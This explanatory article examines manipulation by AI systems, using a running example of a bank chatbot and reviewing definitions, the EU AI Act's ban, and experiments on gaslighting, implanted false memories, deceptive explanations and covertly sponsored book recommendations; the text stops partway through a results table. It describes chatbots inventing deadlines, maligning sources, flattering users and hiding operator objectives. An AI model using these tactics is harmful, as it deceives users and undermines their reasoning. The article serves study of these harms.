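# Manipulation by AI systems: how it works, how it can be detected and how common it is

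## What counts as manipulation by an AI system

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences their beliefs or actions by bypassing or degrading their reasoning. For example, a chatbot manipulates a customer if it makes them feel guilty for hesitating over a purchase, but not if it lays out the prices for them to compare. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. People use them as assistants, advisers and companions. The company or person that deploys a model, called the operator, writes its standing instructions, which users usually do not see.

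The debate over manipulation by AI systems predates chatbots and grew out of targeted advertising. Public concern rose sharply when the data firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that conversation adds to the problem, because a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and influence a user in steps too small to notice, while no human reviews the vast majority of the exchanges.

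### Six terms in one conversation

Suppose Elena has €10,000 in an instant-access account that pays 2 per cent a year, and asks her bank's chatbot what to do with it. The chatbot recommends the bank's five-year bond, which pays 3 per cent but charges €300 for early withdrawal. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the chatbot supports the recommendation.

The AI system might tell Elena that the bond would earn about €100 a year more, but that withdrawing early would cost her three years of that gain, so the bond suits only money she won't need early. This is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that they can examine. Elena must also be able to follow the argument. El-Sayed and colleagues count arguments in impenetrable jargon as disguised manipulation.

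The chatbot might instead ask how she will explain to her daughter that she passed up the chance. This question is manipulative, even though it contains no false statement, because it appeals to guilt, which has no bearing on whether she can spare the money for five years.

If the chatbot tells Elena that the offer closes at midnight when the bank has set no deadline, it deceives her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as a special case of manipulation that works by planting false beliefs, and most later writers on AI do the same. True statements can also create false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by truthfully listing recent crashes. A list of real bank failures could frighten Elena in the same way, even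 if insurance fully covers her deposit.

Coercion takes away a person's acceptable options without impairing their reasoning. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that the bank will close the account that receives her wages unless she buys a bond. She may be reasoning well if she gives in, because the bank has left her only one acceptable choice.

Persuasion is the general word for influence on beliefs or behaviour that a person can, at least in theory, resist. The figures, the guilt and the false deadline all count as persuasion, but the threat does not. Usage varies, and Susser and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for rational influence.

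A nudge, finally, changes the setting of a choice without removing options or altering their price. For example, the application form might open with the bond already ticked. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues say it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in how people decide or corrects for one. The pre-ticked box looks manipulative by that test because it relies on Elena's inertia. A prominent notice about the withdrawal charge is also a nudge, but it helps her think through the decision.

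Real conversations mix these. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) doubt that there is always a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. A chatbot could tell Elena about the 3 per cent and leave out the €300 without saying anything false.

### Harm from the method and harm from the result

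El-Sayed and colleagues offer the definition that is easiest to apply to a model's text. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. The system generates and communicates it in a manner likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or by misrepresenting information.
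3. It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

Because the definition includes the word "likely", an output can count as manipulation even if it doesn't affect the user. The definition also doesn't mention intent or concealment, although both are part of the older account by Susser and colleagues, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote before giving their own.

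The third condition is important because shortcuts are often sensible. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) notes that people accept most testimony at face value, without conscious deliberation, and that nobody calls this manipulation. It also notes that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without obviously bypassing reason. A definition that asks whether an output degrades a decision can handle some of these cases, but it requires a judgement about what a good decision would have been.

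This definition leads to a distinction between two harms. Process harm is the wrong that the method itself does to a person's reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the persuasion succeeds. Rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still end badly. In Elena's case, there could be either harm alone, both or neither.

| What the chatbot does | Elena never needs the money early | Elena's boiler fails and she pays the €300 |
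|---|---|---|
| Gives the figures and the charge | No harm | Outcome harm only |
| Invents a midnight deadline | Process harm only | Both harms |

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is underweight. Their scheme assumes that manipulation always damages autonomy or the integrity of a person's thinking. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, distinguishes this strong claim from the weaker one that manipulation often undermines autonomy. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough to justify looking at methods. An act that causes process harm is not necessarily wrong overall, since a large enough benefit may outweigh the harm.

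### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting some vulnerability in how the target decides, and the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This explains why people feel played when they find out. It also distinguishes manipulation from argument and threats, which are both open. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Concealment also helps the manipulator because people who feel pushed tend to resist, which psychologists call reactance.

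*(Online) Manipulation*, by the philosopher Klenk, describes cases in which the target recognizes the manipulation. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. A woman approaching thirty knows that advertisers are targeting her with baby products and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk's later article adds the "roach motel", a subscription so tedious to cancel that even customers who understand the design give up.

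Susser and colleagues anticipated examples like the guilt trip. They suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, so the target has faced only an attempt at manipulation. Once she knows about the influence, she can allow for it as she would any other. This reply works fairly well for the father but badly for the advertisements, because the woman knows about them and tries to allow for them but cannot.

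Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, whether it took place depends on the victim. A salesman's trick would not count as manipulation if the buyer saw through it, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less alert buyer. This view may also lead policymakers to train the public to be vigilant when they should restrain the manipulators.

Carroll and colleagues still lean towards requiring covertness. They argue that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. The daughter fits neither description, because she does not welcome the pressure but remains free to go.

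Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, which he later calls "indifferent" influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the target any reasons to act. This definition fits automated systems well, but it is broad. A bank that tests a hundred messages and keeps the one that sells best would be manipulating its customers even if that message were an honest table of rates. The definition also covers parents who steer small children, which Klenk accepts because he does not take the word "manipulation" to imply wrongdoing.

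Much of the disagreement weakens if manipulation and covert influence are separate properties. Manipulation concerns how an influence affects a person's reasoning. Influence is covert when its existence, aim or sponsor is hidden from the person. The father's guilt trip is manipulative but open. A chatbot that gives Elena accurate figures but conceals that the bank told it to favour the bond exerts covert influence, even if every sentence would count as rational persuasion.

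### Judging a machine

Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that designers did not intend. They sort existing definitions by four criteria (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how to establish each one in an AI system.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so raises its training reward. Researchers can look for one with a causal influence diagram, a graph that runs from the system's decisions, through the relevant facts about the world, to the quantity that training maximises. If the bank trains its chatbot on sales, one path leads from the message to Elena's sense of urgency, then to the purchase, then to the reward. Because that path passes through her state of mind, training favours messages that alter it. If the bank rewarded only the accuracy of quoted rates, checked against its price list, the path would not exist. An incentive alone does not prove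 that a system manipulates people, since the system may lack the data or the capacity to act on it. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in its training text.

*Intent* is harder because philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs at all. Carroll and colleagues use a minimal definition, under which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a chatbot producing a guilt trip once while trying phrases at random. One formal test in their review counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none was better, judged by the system's own goals and model of the world. Nobody can directly observe a language model's goals or its model of the world.

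A test based on behaviour is more practical because it requires no theory of machine minds. Jones and Bergen call deception "strategic" when a system can produce the truth but deceives selectively, depending on its instructions or rewards. If the bank's chatbot invents deadlines only for the product with the highest margin, that is evidence of strategic deception.

Susser and colleagues include intent in their definition of manipulation. Klenk objects with the case of a website owner who runs automated tests of page designs and lets the software install whichever sells most. The chosen design may be thoroughly manipulative even though nobody meant to trick anyone. Klenk has the better argument about whether the page manipulates its visitors, because the owner's innocence has some bearing on whom to blame but seems irrelevant to that question.

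To measure *covertness*, a researcher can ask users whether they noticed any influence, but users may be mistaken, and asking encourages them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest using people's understanding of how the system works as a proxy. It remains unclear whether the decision procedure, the training, or the presence of an AI has to be hidden for influence to count as covert.

*Harm* has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise. Without the chatbot, Elena might have left her money at 2 per cent or bought something worse from a competitor, and whether the chatbot harmed her depends on which alternative we assume. Harm is even harder to judge when the effect is on beliefs, because people's opinions drift anyway and deciding which changes are harmful is partly political.

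### The European Union's legal test

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits manipulation by AI systems only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the people manipulated or to others. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, under the same harm condition.

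The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left both provisions on manipulation unchanged and added bans on certain AI-generated sexual material, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Legislators extended the ban to systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also require no human intent to deceive, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and they treat an appeal to reason and emotion as lawful persuasion if it also explains the system's objectives and functioning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had proposed that "purposefully", when applied to machines, should mean that the manipulation follows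 a systematic pattern rather than occurring by chance.

In the lower left cell of the table, the chatbot invents the deadline, and Elena buys the bond and earns €100 a year more than before. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the output is manipulative and has already done harm. The ban in Article 5 does not apply, even though the deceptive technique and the distorted decision may both be present, because significant harm neither followed nor was likely. The ban may well apply if the chatbot sends the same message to a man who needs his savings for next month's rent and the bond carries a ruinous withdrawal charge.

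The threshold is uncertain. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. A recital of the act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes harms that accumulate over time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading because a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action, according to a companion article in its *Red Lines*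 series. None of this makes Elena's false deadline legal, because consumer protection law still applies alongside the act.

### Where the aim comes from

A chatbot may push the bond because the bank wrote "promote the bond and do not mention this" into its instructions. It then has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without telling the user. The tendency may instead come from training. According to Jones and Bergen, the model may have learned from manipulative language in its training text, or developers may have rewarded it for outputs that happened to be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues describe how the reward can go wrong. Developers commonly train models to win the approval of human raters, and a model can win approval by means other than a good answer. One result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of what is true. A sycophantic chatbot would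 praise Elena's plan to lock up her money if she was already keen on it.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies "influence and manipulation" as malicious use, which fits the chatbot instructed to manipulate better than the one that learned to in training. Deleting an instruction removes a hidden objective that came from the operator, whereas a learned tendency is present wherever the model is used, and only the developer can train it away. The two can also combine, as when an operator asks only for more sales and the model uses guilt trips that nobody at the bank thought of. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, and deployers should not bypass them.

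### How to read the measurements

Researchers who test for manipulation measure propensity and efficacy, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. Propensity is how often a model produces manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as appealing to guilt or trying to make users doubt their own perception. Researchers often count these cues with an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' text. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after the interaction. Experiments with human participants, such as Google DeepMind's, try to measure this change.

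Researchers measure efficacy in several units. Suppose that 20 of 100 customers buy the bond after a neutral conversation and 30 of 100 after a manipulative one. The purchase rate is 10 *percentage points* higher, which is a 50 per cent increase in sales. For answers on a rating scale, researchers often divide the shift by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 60th percentile. An *odds ratio* compares odds, which are the number of people who buy divided by the number who do not. Here the odds rise from 20/80, or 0.25, to 30/70, or about 0.43, so the odds ratio is about 1.7, even though customers became only 1.5 times as likely to buy. The same odds ratio can also correspond to very different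 absolute changes. An odds ratio of 1.7 raises a purchase rate of 50 per cent to about 63 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent only to about 1.7 per cent. All these figures depend on the comparison group. A manipulative chatbot will appear more effective when compared with no conversation than when compared with an honest chatbot that recommends the same bond.

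## Undermining trust in sources and in one's own perception

People learn most of what they know from others, and they check it against what they have seen and remember. An AI system can therefore change a person's belief without arguing about it, by changing how much they trust those sources or their own mind. Suppose Elena reads on an independent consumer website that the bank's bond is a poor choice for someone with no other savings. The bank's chatbot could answer that point, or it could avoid discussing the bond by telling her that such websites will write anything for a commission or that she has probably misunderstood the article.

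In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) check a model's text for eight manipulative cues, including these two tactics. *Inducing doubt in one's environment* means making users uncertain by questioning the information they get from people and institutions around them, such as the news media. *Inducing doubt in one's perception* means questioning a person's perspective, abilities or memory of events. It includes gaslighting, an attempt to destabilise someone's sense of reality.

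Suppose the chatbot told Elena on Tuesday that she could withdraw her money without a fee, and on Thursday she reminds it. If it denies saying so, it is lying about one fact. If it adds that customers often get muddled about money and that she seemed confused on Tuesday too, it is gaslighting her, because it gives her a reason to distrust her memory in general. She can defend herself by checking the record of the chat, if the app keeps one.

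Another cue on the list, *othering and maligning*, covers attributing bad qualities to a group or blaming it unfairly. When aimed at a rival source, it creates doubt about the environment by attacking the source's character. A reader who accepts that "the people behind that website despise ordinary savers" will probably discount every figure in the site's article, even though the claim disputes none of them.

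An AI system can also use this method to protect a claim it has already made. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) imagines a reader who doubts a headline blaming vaccine production for the climate crisis. An AI assistant defends the headline with technical detail. When the reader, still sceptical, consults a reputable medical website, the assistant dismisses the website as limited and claims that leading climate scientists support its own account.

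### What lower trust does to the evidence

A short calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose Elena thinks the bond is as likely to suit her as not, and then reads on the website that it does not. She believes the website is right 90 per cent of the time, so she would expect this verdict nine times in ten if the bond were unsuitable and one time in ten if it were suitable. The verdict is therefore nine times as likely if the bond is unsuitable. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, she should multiply her odds against the bond by nine, from even to 9 to 1.

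Suppose the chatbot has led her to think that the website is right only 60 per cent of the time. The verdict is then only 1.5 times (60/40) as likely if the bond is unsuitable as if it is suitable, so her odds that it is unsuitable rise only to 1.5 to 1. The article has not changed, and the chatbot has said nothing false about the bond.

If the source errs equally often in both directions, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is how often she thinks the source is right. The loss of trust matters most when the person starts out inclined to disagree with the source. In the right-hand column below, Elena was inclined to buy and put the chance that the bond was unsuitable at only 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4.

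| How often Elena thinks the website is right | Her belief that the bond is unsuitable, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 14% |

In the right-hand column, a website's warning changes her mind if she trusts the website at 90 per cent, but not at 60 per cent. At 50 per cent the website is no more reliable than a coin toss, so she can ignore it. Below that, its warning is evidence in favour of the bond. Successful maligning can lower a listener's trust this much, since people who regard a source as a habitual liar may take its warning as a recommendation.

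The chatbot can lower Elena's trust in the website without convincing her that it is bad. Suppose she comes to think the site is equally likely to be honest and right 90 per cent of the time, or paid by a competitor and right 30 per cent of the time. Her overall estimate of its accuracy is then 60 per cent. The chatbot might be able to raise this doubt without saying anything false, just by asking a question such as "Do you know who funds them?"

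Other sources help less if she has come to distrust them too. If she trusts each at only 60 per cent, six independent websites must agree to outweigh one that she trusts at 90 per cent. A bad argument about the bond affects only her view of the bond, but lower trust in the website also makes her give less weight to what she reads there about mortgages next year.

The same formula describes gaslighting if we treat Elena's memory as a source. She remembers that the chatbot promised free withdrawals, and the chatbot denies it. If she considers her memory 90 per cent reliable and the chatbot 80 per cent reliable, and had no prior view of who was right, the odds are 9 to 4 that she remembers correctly. If the chatbot persuades her that she often mixes such things up, and she lowers her estimate of her memory's reliability to 60 per cent, the odds become 1.5 to 4. She now thinks the chatbot is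 73 per cent likely to be right, although she considers it no more reliable than before.

Real people do not weigh evidence so exactly, but the calculation shows that good reasoning alone is no defence. Even a listener who reasons perfectly can be misled if manipulation has distorted her initial estimate of how reliable her sources are.

### Criticism that a source deserves

Many sources deserve criticism. If the website really is right only 60 per cent of the time, a chatbot that lowers Elena's trust in it from 90 to 60 per cent has corrected her, and her odds should be 1.5 to 1. The definition used by Akbulut and colleagues does not separate correction from manipulation, because "raising questions about the validity of information" describes what a good librarian does as well as what a propagandist does. The difference depends mainly on whether the criticism brings the person's trust closer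 to the source's actual record, and on whether the person can check it.

The chatbot might tell Elena that the website earns commission from two competing banks and that its article quotes last year's withdrawal charge, with links to evidence for both. She can then check these claims and see which parts of the article to discount. If the chatbot instead says "You can't believe those sites", she has nothing specific to check, and the remark dismisses everything they publish. Selective facts can also mislead, for example if the chatbot lists three corrections that the website issued this year but omits that it published two thousand articles.

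Double standards are another warning sign, as when a chatbot mentions the website's commission but not the bank's own interest in the sale. The bank's interest does not make the criticism wrong, and the commission is still worth knowing about. A further sign is criticism that leaves the person with nobody to consult except the assistant, as in the vaccine example. Honest critics can usually name a better source.

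Questioning someone's perception can be legitimate for the same reasons. People misremember, and a system that never said so would confirm their false beliefs. An honest correction addresses the specific memory and shows the evidence, such as the transcript of Tuesday's chat, whereas gaslighting treats one alleged mistake as a sign that the person is generally not competent to judge.

These distinctions are hard to apply at scale. In simulated conversations, Akbulut and colleagues asked the model only to help a user reach a decision. An LLM judge found manipulative cues in 1.9 per cent of the responses, but doubt about the environment was more prominent there than in conversations where the model was trying to persuade. Some of the responses flagged for this cue may have been sensible advice to be careful with a source. The ambiguity is a problem because doubt about the environment was also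 one of the cues associated with more belief change when the researchers tested the model on people.

### Planting false memories

Gaslighting makes people distrust a correct memory. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have studied a related method, in which an AI system adds a false detail to a person's memory. A person who accepts the detail can go on trusting their memory, because they now seem to remember the detail themselves.

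The method works because people partly reconstruct their memories. They fill gaps with what they expect or have heard since, and they can lose track of where a detail came from. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author of the three studies described below, built much of this field. In an early experiment, she and Palmer showed people a film of a car accident, and their estimates of the speed varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "smashed". In her later "Lost in the Mall" study, a quarter of participants came to report a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre. In a larger replication, 35 per cent did.

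*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) applied this to police interviews. The researchers showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

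The first group answered on a written form. The second answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot introduced as an AI police interviewer. The third talked to a language model that asked these questions and commented on the answers. The researchers had instructed it to agree with the witness and reinforce what they said. If a witness said there had been a camera, the model told them they were correct, speculated that the camera had captured the robbers' vehicle and praised their attention to detail. The fourth group, the control, had no interview. All four groups then took a memory test, and again a week later.

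| Interview | False memories at once (out of 5) | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Language model told to agree | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who talked to the language model accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4 per cent. Chan and colleagues also mistakenly describe this percentage as a share of users. Much of the increase over the control group came from the leading questions. The scripted chatbot, which made no comments, accounts for nearly two-thirds of that increase, and its result did not differ significantly from that of the written form. The rest of the increase came from the language model's encouragement.

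The false memories lasted, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the control group's errors nearly doubled over the week. People who had talked to the model therefore went from having 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group to 1.8 times as many. At first, they were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. Confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the groups, so the model had added false memories without making people doubt what they had really seen.

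The interviewer was deliberately bad, so the result shows what an operator could achieve with one line of instructions. It is weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant would question a witness.

In a later experiment, described in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then assigned them to one of five conditions: an honest summary, a misleading summary, a discussion with an honest chatbot, a discussion with a misleading one, or neither a summary nor a discussion. Hedrih (2026) gives the details in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the misleading version mixed false points with true ones. Participants then said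 whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five were misinformation.

The people who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. According to the paper's abstract, the summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

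This result is closer to gaslighting than the robbery experiment was in one respect, because people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their *correct* memories than people in the honest conditions. Mixing false points with true ones apparently made them less sure of the true ones. However, participants were tested straight afterwards, on articles in which they had no personal stake. Outside the laboratory, they could also have reread the article.

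Pictures can have a similar effect, and many people use photographs as a record of their own past. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again. A second group saw the set after the researchers had used an AI tool to alter half the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle, removing signs of melting ice or changing a woman's expression. A third saw five-second AI videos made from the original photographs, and a fourth saw videos made from the altered ones. The researchers then asked the participants about the original photographs.

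On the 12 questions that mattered, the first group gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers. People who had seen altered photographs averaged 3.8, and those who had seen videos of the altered photographs averaged 4.6. People who had seen videos of the unaltered photographs averaged 2.8, which was not significantly more than the first group. Alterations to people caused the most errors. In the group that saw videos of altered photographs, 45 per cent of answers about people were wrong.

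All the groups saw a label describing the second set of images as AI-enhanced, so a general label did not prevent the effect. The study did not test whether the label reduced the effect, because every group saw one. The first group saw the true photographs twice, and the extra practice may explain part of its better score. A wrong guess also counted as a false memory unless the participant chose "unsure".

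### Explaining away a true report

A system can give people reasons to reject a true report without changing what they remember. Danry and colleagues tested this on 589 Americans. Each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict. The others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and about half of the explanations were deceptive. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the experiment shows what GPT-3 could do at its best.

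In the paper's regression, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, a wrong verdict raised belief by 0.71 points and a deceptive explanation added 0.32. The system was thus better at discrediting true headlines than at promoting false ones, possibly because true headlines start with higher ratings and can drop further.

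The paper's title stresses another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false explanations are more novel or more emotional. It may simply be that people who already lean towards the right answer have little room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them, and a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The researchers did not register this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the effects on belief.

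Trust in AI affected how people responded to a bare verdict. This is expected from the calculation above, because trust in the source is the only reason to accept a bare verdict. Trust did not significantly change the additional effect of an explanation. An explanation gives people other reasons to accept the verdict, so it may influence even those who are wary of the system.

Few traits that might have protected people did so. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the facts they gave did not support their verdict. For true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. The ability to spot a weak argument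 may therefore help people reject false headlines but not help them keep believing true ones.

The earlier version also reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more inclined to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after the AI system gave its feedback, so a fluent explanation may have made them feel well informed.

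### When real evidence looks fake

Fabricated images and recordings can weaken true evidence by making it easier to dismiss as fake. A politician caught on video can claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake, a realistic fabrication made with AI. The law professors Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend, and it grows as the public learns how realistic deepfakes are.

Some loss of trust in video is reasonable as fakes become more common. Suppose a corrupt minister has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a genuine video of a bribe, and an honest minister has a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in a convincing fake. A video then multiplies the odds that a minister is corrupt by 100. If fakes of honest ministers become ten times as common, it multiplies them by only about ten. A corrupt minister can try to discredit a genuine video by making people believe that fakes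 are more common than they are.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (*American Political Science Review*, 2025), tested whether this works. In five survey experiments, the researchers showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians involved. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, which is a way of inducing doubt about the environment. Others blamed the story on the politician's opponents to rally supporters, which is closer to maligning. Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing, and both worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

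The claims largely failed against video evidence. They also did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so the dividend seems to have come from doubt about the particular story. The failure with video may not last, because the experiments predate widely available, convincing AI video. The claims also came from politicians, and the experiments did not test an AI system, which could make the same claim privately to each user who asks it whether a recording is genuine.

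Warnings about fakes can do similar damage even when no one is lying. In two survey experiments published in 2022, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them recognise manipulated videos but made them more likely to think that real political videos were fake.

A field experiment from 2025 suggests that people may respond to such doubts by relying more on a source they know. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and they also trusted the newspaper itself less. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 per cent immediately afterwards, and five months later subscriber retention was 1.1 per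 cent higher than among readers who had not seen the demonstration. Campante and colleagues reason that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when unreliable material is everywhere. This applies only while readers can still tell which newspaper is reliable, and an AI system that maligns a particular source makes that harder to judge.

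## Hidden steering inside ordinary help

An AI system can steer people by how it answers their questions, without discrediting any source. Suppose Elena asks her bank's chatbot where to keep €10,000 for the next few years. Any useful answer leaves out most of the savings products on the market, lists one of the remaining products first and describes some more fully than others. This helps Elena, who does not want to read about four hundred accounts, but it also affects what she buys, and she cannot see why the chatbot chose those products or that order.

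*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive persuasion, or influence through how a system selects and presents options. In active persuasion, the system openly tries to talk someone into something.

### Where a hidden objective can enter

Suppose the bank has told the chatbot to favour its five-year bond without saying so. The instruction can take effect before the chatbot writes its answer, because assistants of this kind often turn the user's message into a search of a product database. If the chatbot searches for "fixed-rate savings" instead of "savings", the results will exclude every instant-access account. The chatbot can also shape Elena's request by asking what return she hopes for but not when she will need the money. Her reply then makes the bond look like what she wanted.

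The next step is *selection*. The database may return fifty products, but the chatbot shows only five. A competitor's bond with a better rate and no withdrawal charge can be missing, and Elena has no reason to object because nothing in the answer is false. *Ordering* then determines which of the five she reads first, and perhaps which she reads at all.

*Framing* means choosing between true descriptions. The chatbot can say that the bond pays "50 per cent more interest" than Elena's current account, or "an extra €100 a year". It can describe the withdrawal charge as "a one-off €300", or as "three years of the extra interest". *Omission* means leaving out the charge, or mentioning drawbacks only for the other four products. If Elena asks whether there is anything better, the chatbot can run another slanted search, or compare the bond with the weakest alternative on the list.

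Honest advisers do all this too, because no order is neutral and an answer that left nothing out would be useless. A hidden objective changes what these choices depend on. If the chatbot puts the bond first both for customers who need their money in five months and for those who can wait ten years, it is not basing the order on their needs. An auditor can find this pattern by sending the chatbot many requests that differ in one detail, but Elena sees only her own conversation.

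The influence is covert at every step, but some steps are more manipulative than others. Listing the bond first in an otherwise accurate answer is a fairly mild nudge, whereas leaving out the charge misrepresents the product.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far ordering and framing can change what people choose. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20 per cent of the time.

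One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, two of them Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B) and three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2). For each search, the chatbot showed five books, one of them sponsored. The four groups differed in how the chatbot promoted that book:

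- With *placement*, it put the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's own descriptions.
- With *persuasion*, it wrote the descriptions itself, under instructions to push users strongly towards the sponsored book and never to disclose this.
- With *labels*, it had the same task, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
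- With *concealment*, its instructions were to persuade subtly enough that users would not notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed a bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
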